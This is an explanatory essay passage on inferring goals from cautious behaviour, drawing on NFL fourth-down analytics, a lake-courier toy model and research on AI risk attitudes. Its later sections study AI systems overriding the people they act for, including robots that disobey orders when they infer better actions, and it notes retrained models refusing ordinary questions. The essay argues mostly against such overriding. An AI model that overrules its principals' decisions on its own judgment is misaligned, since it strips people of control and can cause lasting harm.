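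Lopez then repeated Yam and Lopez's earlier analysis using the 2017 to 2019 seasons. The benefit of boldness fell by about 40%, from 0.35 extra wins a year with rounded distances to 0.22 with exact ones. Matching teams on the recorded facts had probably made the bias worse, because in situations where coaches seldom go for it, the few teams that did were more than half a yard closer to the first down than those that kicked.

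This is *selection bias*, in which the cases where people chose to act differ from the cases where they didn't. The same bias could make a machine cross the lake too often. Suppose the 80% figure comes only from the courier's own crossings, and the courier crosses only on mornings when the ice looks firm. On the other 90% of mornings, the ice holds half the time, so crossing would earn 5 on average, less than the road's 6. A machine that applied the 80% figure every morning would always cross, with a predicted average of 8 per trip. It would actually average 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, less than the courier's 6.2.

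The record also misses advantages other than distance. Coaches with better teams go for it more often when they have a real choice, while weaker teams more often fall so far behind that they have to. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, modeled the decision and its result together for all fourth downs from 2014 to 2021, so that unrecorded advantages could affect both. In this analysis, success rates based only on actual attempts were too high for short distances and too low for long ones. A model that relied on those rates would therefore favor going for it too often on fourth and short, and could favor it too rarely on fourth and long.

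Romer's use of third-down plays avoids much of this problem, because teams almost always run an ordinary play on third down. Romer also checked whether coaches had private information. If they went for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, their attempts should have done better than third-down plays. Across 1,338 attempts, the results were almost identical. However, Daly-Grafstein's findings suggest that this check could miss private information, because better results from well-chosen attempts could be offset by worse results from desperate ones.

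Inflated success rates also distort the preference reading. A learner that assumes a 64% chance of success when the coach faces 50% has to infer extra caution to explain a punt. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that these biases may exaggerate the gap between the coaches and the model.

The models' advice was also less certain than it looked. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, point out that hundreds of thousands of plays come from only 4,101 games, and that all plays in a game share one result. They refitted their model to 101 resampled versions of the data and counted how often its advice stayed the same. In one 2023 game, the model estimated a gain of 1.1 percentage points from going for it, but the field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models. The advice was stable enough for confidence in only 48% of all fourth-down decisions from 2018 to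 2022, and 27% were too uncertain to call.

Coaches still look cautious after all of these corrections. When Brill and colleagues were confident about the right choice, coaches made it on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. The resampling does not account for mistakes in the model itself, such as leaving out which play the coach had in mind, so some of the kicks counted as errors may have been sound. But the gap between the two rates is good evidence that most coaches were more cautious than winning required.

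### Blame, dismissal and later seasons

A coach may also have reasons that the team doesn't share. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) argues that people blame a coach when an attempt fails but don't notice the first down his team might have gained when he punts. In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018), Owens and Roach used earlier records to predict which college coaches were likely to be fired or promoted. Coaches likely to be fired went for it less often, and those likely to be promoted did so more often. Team weakness could explain part of this pattern, since coaches of weak teams are in more danger of being fired and their attempts probably fail more often.

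If a coach punts for fear of being fired, the choice may be sensible for the coach but bad for the team's owner. As in the courier example, the observer doesn't see the penalty for failure. To improve the decision, a learner would have to identify whose goal it was serving, the coach's or the owner's.

Romer proposed a way to separate preference from error. If coaches dislike swings in the chance of winning, their behavior should stay the same, but if they are misjudging the odds, better data and analysis should gradually make them bolder. They have become much bolder. According to Fox Sports, teams on fourth and 1 in the opponent's half went for it 70% of the time in 2014 and 88% in 2024. The 2025 season set a record for the fewest punts per game (Newsday, 2026), although a new kickoff rule and longer field goals also contributed. In October 2026, Detroit's coach went for it on his own 24-yard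 line late in a game, and *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more* (Smith, 2026) still calls that choice surprising.

The success rate on those fourth-and-1 attempts rose from 64% to 72% over the same decade. If coaches had been kicking mainly because they could see that an attempt would fail, the extra attempts should have lowered the success rate. Better short-yardage plays may have hidden such a drop. Brill and colleagues note that one team's pushing play works far more often than the league average.

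The trend favors error over a fixed dislike of risk, but it doesn't rule out fear of blame. Once owners and fans expect boldness, a failed attempt brings a coach less blame, so even a coach who always understood the odds will go for it more often. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* suggests that Chicago and Arizona went for it too often between 2021 and 2025. Coaches who were only correcting their estimates would have less reason to go too far than coaches following a fashion. An owner could test for fear of blame by guaranteeing a cautious coach's job for several seasons and seeing whether the coach punts less.

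## Why an AI that corrects human caution can do harm

Analysts who tell a coach to punt less are claiming that some of the coach's decisions were mistakes. An AI that has to do better than its demonstrators must make the same kind of claim about their decisions. If it mistakes their caution for error, it removes the caution, and a more capable AI removes it more thoroughly.

### Improvement needs a theory of mistakes

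In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a deliberately simplified version of goal inference. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even under these conditions.

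Accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help a machine do better than the courier. A perfectly accurate model of the courier detours on 90% of trips and earns 6.2 on average, just as the courier does. To improve on that, a machine has to act differently from the courier on some trips, and its model of the courier's errors determines whether it drops the detours or the crossings. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair."

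Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that a person's goals cannot be separated from their way of deciding using behavior alone. Christiano makes the more practical point that ordinary progress in AI will probably improve predictions of what people do, but better predictions don't identify which parts of that behavior to keep. He accepts that simple error models have worked well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

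When the error model is wrong, extra capability makes the result worse. Suppose again that a lost parcel contains medicine and does 60 units of harm, so that crossing averages −4. The courier, who crosses on 10% of trips, averages 5. An assistant that persuades the courier to cross on half of all trips lowers the average to 1, and a machine that takes over and crosses on every trip lowers it to −4. If the company's records leave out the harm, the recorded averages are 6.2, 7 and 8, so the results appear to improve as crossing becomes more frequent.

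### Why the wrong theory can look right

More data does not protect a learner from this. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. One version of the learner assumed that Alice plans well apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the estimate jumped back almost to where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to random slips. A second version allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

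The first version made both errors a standard learner can make about the courier. It explained the behavior with a preference the courier didn't have, and then it treated the behavior as carelessness.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the simpler one. A model can misread caution in the same way, because a precaution may matter only on rare days. Suppose a courier prods the ice with a pole every morning, crosses on 99 mornings and turns back on the hundredth. A model that treats the prodding as an empty habit predicts the route correctly 99% of the time, but a machine built on that model would leave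 the pole at home even on the morning when the courier needs it.

### A robot that may disobey

Whether a machine should overrule people depends on how good its model of them is. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this with simulated people and robots. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knows the weights. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5 (the paper gives the inverse, 2). The robot infers the weights from the orders so far and takes whichever action looks best, even if the person ordered a different one.

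The researchers measured the *autonomy advantage*, which is the average extra reward from acting this way instead of obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

If a robot has a correct model and averages over the weights consistent with the person's orders, it provably never does worse on average than an obedient robot. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person never errs. People who make more errors leave the robot more room to improve on obedience, although it takes longer to learn from them.

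When the robot's model left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often, and the person was sometimes worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still reached its full advantage over an always-obedient robot in the end. A wrong β had no effect on the actions of a robot that used maximum likelihood. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

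A robot that considers only average pay has no feature for the courier's dislike of the gamble. Milli and colleagues propose a way to check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether weights inferred from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

At the lake, the check works if the designer has specified that more pay is better. No allowed weight on pay can then explain a detour, so about nine trips in ten fail the check and the robot defers. If the designer also allows negative weights, the check can miss the problem, because a detour on its own fits a courier who wants less pay and every order passes. On the mixed log of lake trips and ordinary roads, the courier chose the option with the higher average pay 52.5% of the time, so the robot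 would then infer a small positive weight on pay and cross the lake on every trip.

The simulated people in these experiments made only random errors, and no round affected the next. The results therefore show how a gap in the model can do harm, but not how often real people's orders contain caution that a robot would misread, or what happens when the damage lasts.

### Four ways the damage grows

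Caution often reflects dangers that are missing from the machine's model. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a sensible plan can look irrational if the person knows more than the learner's model assumes. Suppose a warm spring thins the ice on some mornings, and the courier recognizes the signs but has never mentioned them. The detours may be the only trace of the spring in the data, and a machine that dismisses them as errors loses that warning. A machine can rediscover a common danger by itself. At a failure rate of 20%, it loses its first parcel after about five crossings on average. But a danger that strikes once in 1,000 crossings has a 61% chance of staying hidden for the first 500, and by then the courier has stopped making the trips that would reveal it.

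A capable planner also considers many more options than a person does, and it tends to pick the ones it has overrated. Suppose every path over the ice is worth 5.5 on average, less than the road's 6, and the planner's estimates for these paths have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it considers one path, it prefers the ice 31% of the time. If it considers 20, at least one looks better than the road 99.9% of the time. On average, it estimates the value of the best-looking path at about 7.4, when the true average is still 5.5.

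A safety margin prevents most of these errors. With 20 paths, a machine that left the road only for an estimated gain of at least 2 would choose the ice just 12% of the time. The machine needs this margin more as it searches more options, but a learner that trusts its own estimates would count the margin as a pure loss.

Some losses also rule out later correction. If the first lost parcel ends the courier's job, always crossing earns an average of 40 in total, however long the winter lasts. Taking the road earns more than that by the seventh trip and reaches 600 after 100 trips. A machine that is too cautious loses 2 per trip until someone notices and changes its settings, but one that is too bold may end the job before anyone notices.

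Finally, copies of one machine can all share the same misreading. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a machine that removes the detours, and each machine has a 90% chance of being right. A machine gains 2 per trip if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong and a lost parcel does 60 units of harm, so it gains 0.8 on average. If the machines err independently, about 100 of them are wrong, and the companies together gain about 800 when each makes one trip. If they all run the same model, they have a 90% chance of gaining 2,000 and a 10% chance of losing 10,000. The average is still 800, but gains from correct machines no longer offset losses from wrong ones. Human couriers also misjudge ice, but they don't usually all make the same mistake at the same time.

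### When overriding pays

The same gains and losses determine how sure a machine should be before it overrides the courier. Let p be the probability that the detours are errors and a lost parcel does no harm. If they are errors, crossing gains 8 − 6 = 2 per trip. If a lost parcel does 60 units of harm, crossing loses 6 − (−4) = 10. Overriding therefore pays on average only if

$$2p > 10(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{12} \approx 83\%$$

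In general, with a gain G and a loss L, p must be above L/(G + L). If a lost parcel at this lake does harm C, where C is at least 10, the threshold is 1 − 10/C.

| Harm from a lost parcel | Average for crossing | Loss from wrongly overriding | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | none |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 60 | −4 | 10 | 83% |
| 200 | −32 | 38 | 95% |
| 1,000 | −192 | 198 | 99% |

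The threshold is high only because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The calculation compares plain averages, without assuming that anyone dislikes risk.

This assumes that the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose a machine reports 95% confidence but is right in only 80% of such cases. Overriding then changes the average by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 per trip, although the machine's reported confidence implies a gain. A learner with the wrong model can easily be this overconfident. For example, the machine that queried the cube-root courier for a route assigned almost all its probability to a harm that didn't exist.

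The threshold is much lower for that courier. The cube-root courier values the gamble on the ice the same as a certain 5.12, so crossing leaves them worse off by the equivalent of 0.88 per trip. If the only alternative to error is this mild dislike of risk, 31% confidence that the caution is an error is enough to justify overriding it. Some people will find that figure too low because it gives no weight to the courier's right to decide. The strong argument for leaving caution alone depends on the chance that it guards against a large harm.

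The threshold also falls if the machine can learn from a failure. Suppose 100 trips remain, and the first lost parcel will reveal whether losing a parcel does harm. If the detours were errors, the machine gains 2 on every trip, or 200 in total. If a loss costs 60, the machine crosses five times on average before the first loss, then goes back to detouring, and ends up 50 worse off than if it had always taken the road. Trying the lake is now worthwhile if p is above 50/250 = 20%. The drop from 83% to 20% depends on someone noticing the harm and on the company surviving it.

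### The cost of leaving caution alone

Caution can be expensive. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces an investment firm's comparison of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. An initial $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Someone saving for a distant retirement might regret the conservative choice, even if every cautious decision felt right at the time.

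Caution about one gamble is also harder to justify when many more follow, as the courier's winter totals showed. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that AI agents may let people make some kinds of decision far more often, which would weaken the case for caution in each one.

People also want help with their mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. His behavior fits a love of smoking in almost any circumstances, so a machine that copied every steady habit would keep offering him cigarettes, which few people would want. Football teams, too, seem to have lost games through caution, even if some models recommended too much risk.

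Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She argues that if the seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver needs everyone's permission to set off, but not to repair them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about being deprived of a good chance. An adviser who invests too timidly takes away future income, and treating that as a lesser harm than a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but it doesn't apply to the 83% threshold, which counts a missed gain of 2 in full.

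### Five alternatives to correcting the courier

A designer who doesn't want the machine to remove every detour has several options. The table shows the route the machine would choose at the lake under each option for three couriers with identical logs.

| Response | Detours are habit | A lost parcel costs 60 | Courier dislikes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat detours as errors | lake | lake | lake |
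| Ask for the reason | lake | road | road |
| Defer to the courier | road | road | road |
| Keep detouring until a test shows error | lake after the test | road | road |
| Imitate the attitude to risk | road | road | road |
| Plan cautiously over possible goals | road until the cost is clear, then lake | road | road until the cost is clear, then lake |

Asking has the best result in the table, but only if the courier can explain the detours. When p is below 83%, the machine would otherwise stay on the road, so a reliable answer is worth 2p per trip. Above 83%, it would otherwise cross, so the answer is worth 10(1 − p). The value peaks at the threshold, at about 1.67 per trip, so a machine should ask when it is nearly sure enough to override. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking again after a bad outcome. A machine that has just lost a parcel could remind the courier that the loss had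 a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to keep taking such risks.

Deferring is simple and protects against most gaps in the machine's model. But it also preserves all the courier's bad habits, and it gives no guidance when the courier has left no instructions. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey at first, then overrule more orders as it gathers evidence. That works if the evidence can reveal what the model lacks.

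If the machine keeps the courier's caution until a test shows it is an error, the burden of proof is on the machine. The test might have the courier make practice crossings or fill in a table of the odds and payoffs. If the detours are habit, waiting for ten trips loses 20, as much as wrongly overriding the courier for two trips when a loss is valued at 60. But the tests for improvable choices miss some errors, so the machine may keep the detours for a courier who would have welcomed the change.

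A machine that imitates the courier's attitude to risk can adapt to safer ice, but it keeps making detours that were only habit. It can also take too much risk if it underestimates the harm of a loss. If it attributes the detours to risk aversion, modeled as CVaR at α = 0.4, and assumes that a loss does no harm, it crosses once the prize exceeds 12. But if a loss has a value of −60, the detour is better on average until the prize exceeds 22.5.

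Planning cautiously over possible goals, for instance with CVaR, deals with that error directly, as long as the large cost is among the possibilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues) applies the idea to goals written down by a designer, treating a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the conditions they had in mind. If someone wrote the list of payoffs in summer, when every parcel arrived, the 0 for a lost parcel is weak evidence of what a loss would mean in winter. The machine should therefore consider other values and avoid actions that could be disastrous under some of them. In the paper's experiments, this reduced harmful side effects in unfamiliar environments.

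These options work well together. A machine can keep the detours where a failure could do lasting harm, ask about them when it is close to the threshold, and experiment where it can observe and survive a failure. This still doesn't solve the problem of harms that nobody has thought to include.

### AI agents that choose for their users

AI agents that book travel, manage money or send messages already make risky choices for other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways to design them. A *proxy agent* represents one user and copies their attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has a risk attitude set by its developer, and the user picks a tool from a menu, much as savers pick a conservative or an aggressive fund. They also describe five designs between complete deference and a single attitude for everyone, such as copying the user within limits or setting a different attitude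 for each area of life.

The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with a client's savings and wins. If the client values caution only as a means to having money, they have lost nothing. If they also care about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit. This second view is a reason to prefer proxy agents.

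Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless prefer the menu in most cases. Questionnaires and lottery choices give inconsistent measures of one person's attitude, so an agent that tries to copy it closely may copy the noise. Some users would also choose reckless settings that endanger others. As a starting point, they suggest asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning each person to a broad class. For an international flight, an agent would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours early, average users three hours early and the boldest one hour early. It could then adjust to the user's behavior, but without applying what it learned about flights to decisions about health.

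A menu would be easier to test than thousands of personal agents, and users could see each option's record. But Frey, Bagaïni and their colleagues found that self-reports only weakly predict what people do in risky tasks, so the menu may consistently give a user the wrong attitude to risk. It also makes many users rely on a few models. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that a handful of systems could end up making decisions that millions of people once made separately.

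### What training does to a model's caution

Developers may change a language model's attitude to risk without intending to. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk-taking, repeating each test 100 times. The models differed widely, and those with better safety ratings tended to be somewhat more cautious. To test whether safety training caused this caution, the researchers trained five models further on up to 178 example answers that were harmless, helpful and honest.

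Mistral-7B, which had little such training to begin with, changed the most. In one test, a model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player stakes everything. Mistral's average stake fell from $5.65 to $1.05 after the training. When it had $100, its average stake fell from $58.75 to nothing. When told to love risk, the original model staked $8.16 out of $10 and the retrained version still staked nothing. Across the five models, a 10% increase in ethics scores reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

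Some of the very low stakes may reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than caution, because the retrained models also became more reluctant to name a level of risk at all. Mistral's score on a test of recognizing sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training affected more than its attitude to risk. Still, all five models changed in the same direction, and none of the training examples included a request to invest less.

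In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation. All 12 were risk-averse, and the strongest aversion was nearly four times the weakest. The researchers' method of scoring the portfolios avoids the flaw Apesteguia and Ballester found, in which extreme caution looks like indifference. But the models had to answer at once with a single letter. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that answering quickly made the three models they tested more cautious, so haste could explain some of the caution Buchanan and Foster measured.

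Newer models look less cautious in a different test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) used short realistic scenarios and found that most of the recent models were close to risk-neutral. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six scenarios, especially those about AI autonomy and influence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse about an investment portfolio. These results suggest that one model can be cautious in some areas and neutral in others, but they don't establish that models have become bolder over time, because the two tests used different tasks.

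A risk-neutral agent isn't a safe default for the courier. With the listed payoffs, it would cross the lake for all three couriers in the table above, while a strongly risk-averse agent would take the road for all three. In both cases, the agent follows the attitude to risk that its developer trained into it instead of the courier's own.

Developers can also set a model's attitude to risk on purpose. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model toward a risk penalty of 0.0045 and afterward measured 0.00456 on portfolio choices it had not seen. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports much smaller shifts from an attempt to match human personas. In one model, the fitted weight on losses went from 1.03 to 0.98 for the risk-seeking persona. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training changed risk attitudes more reliably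 than instructions or worked examples did.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training on written descriptions of the intended character changed a model's answers about risk far more than training on demonstrations did. If this holds more widely, a courier's explanation for the detours may teach a language model more than a long log would.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input at each use, including levels it was not trained on. Each user could then have a personal setting without a separate model. Someone still has to supply the right level, and a learner that mistakes habit for caution would supply the wrong one.

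Copies of one model may also be more alike than the people they act for. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 100 agents running Llama-3.3-70B played a game about searching for food near predators. Their risk-taking scores averaged 0.65, compared with 0.74 for 764 people, and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.33. Buchanan and Foster warn that when many such agents trade in one market, their default attitude to risk affects how the whole market allocates resources.
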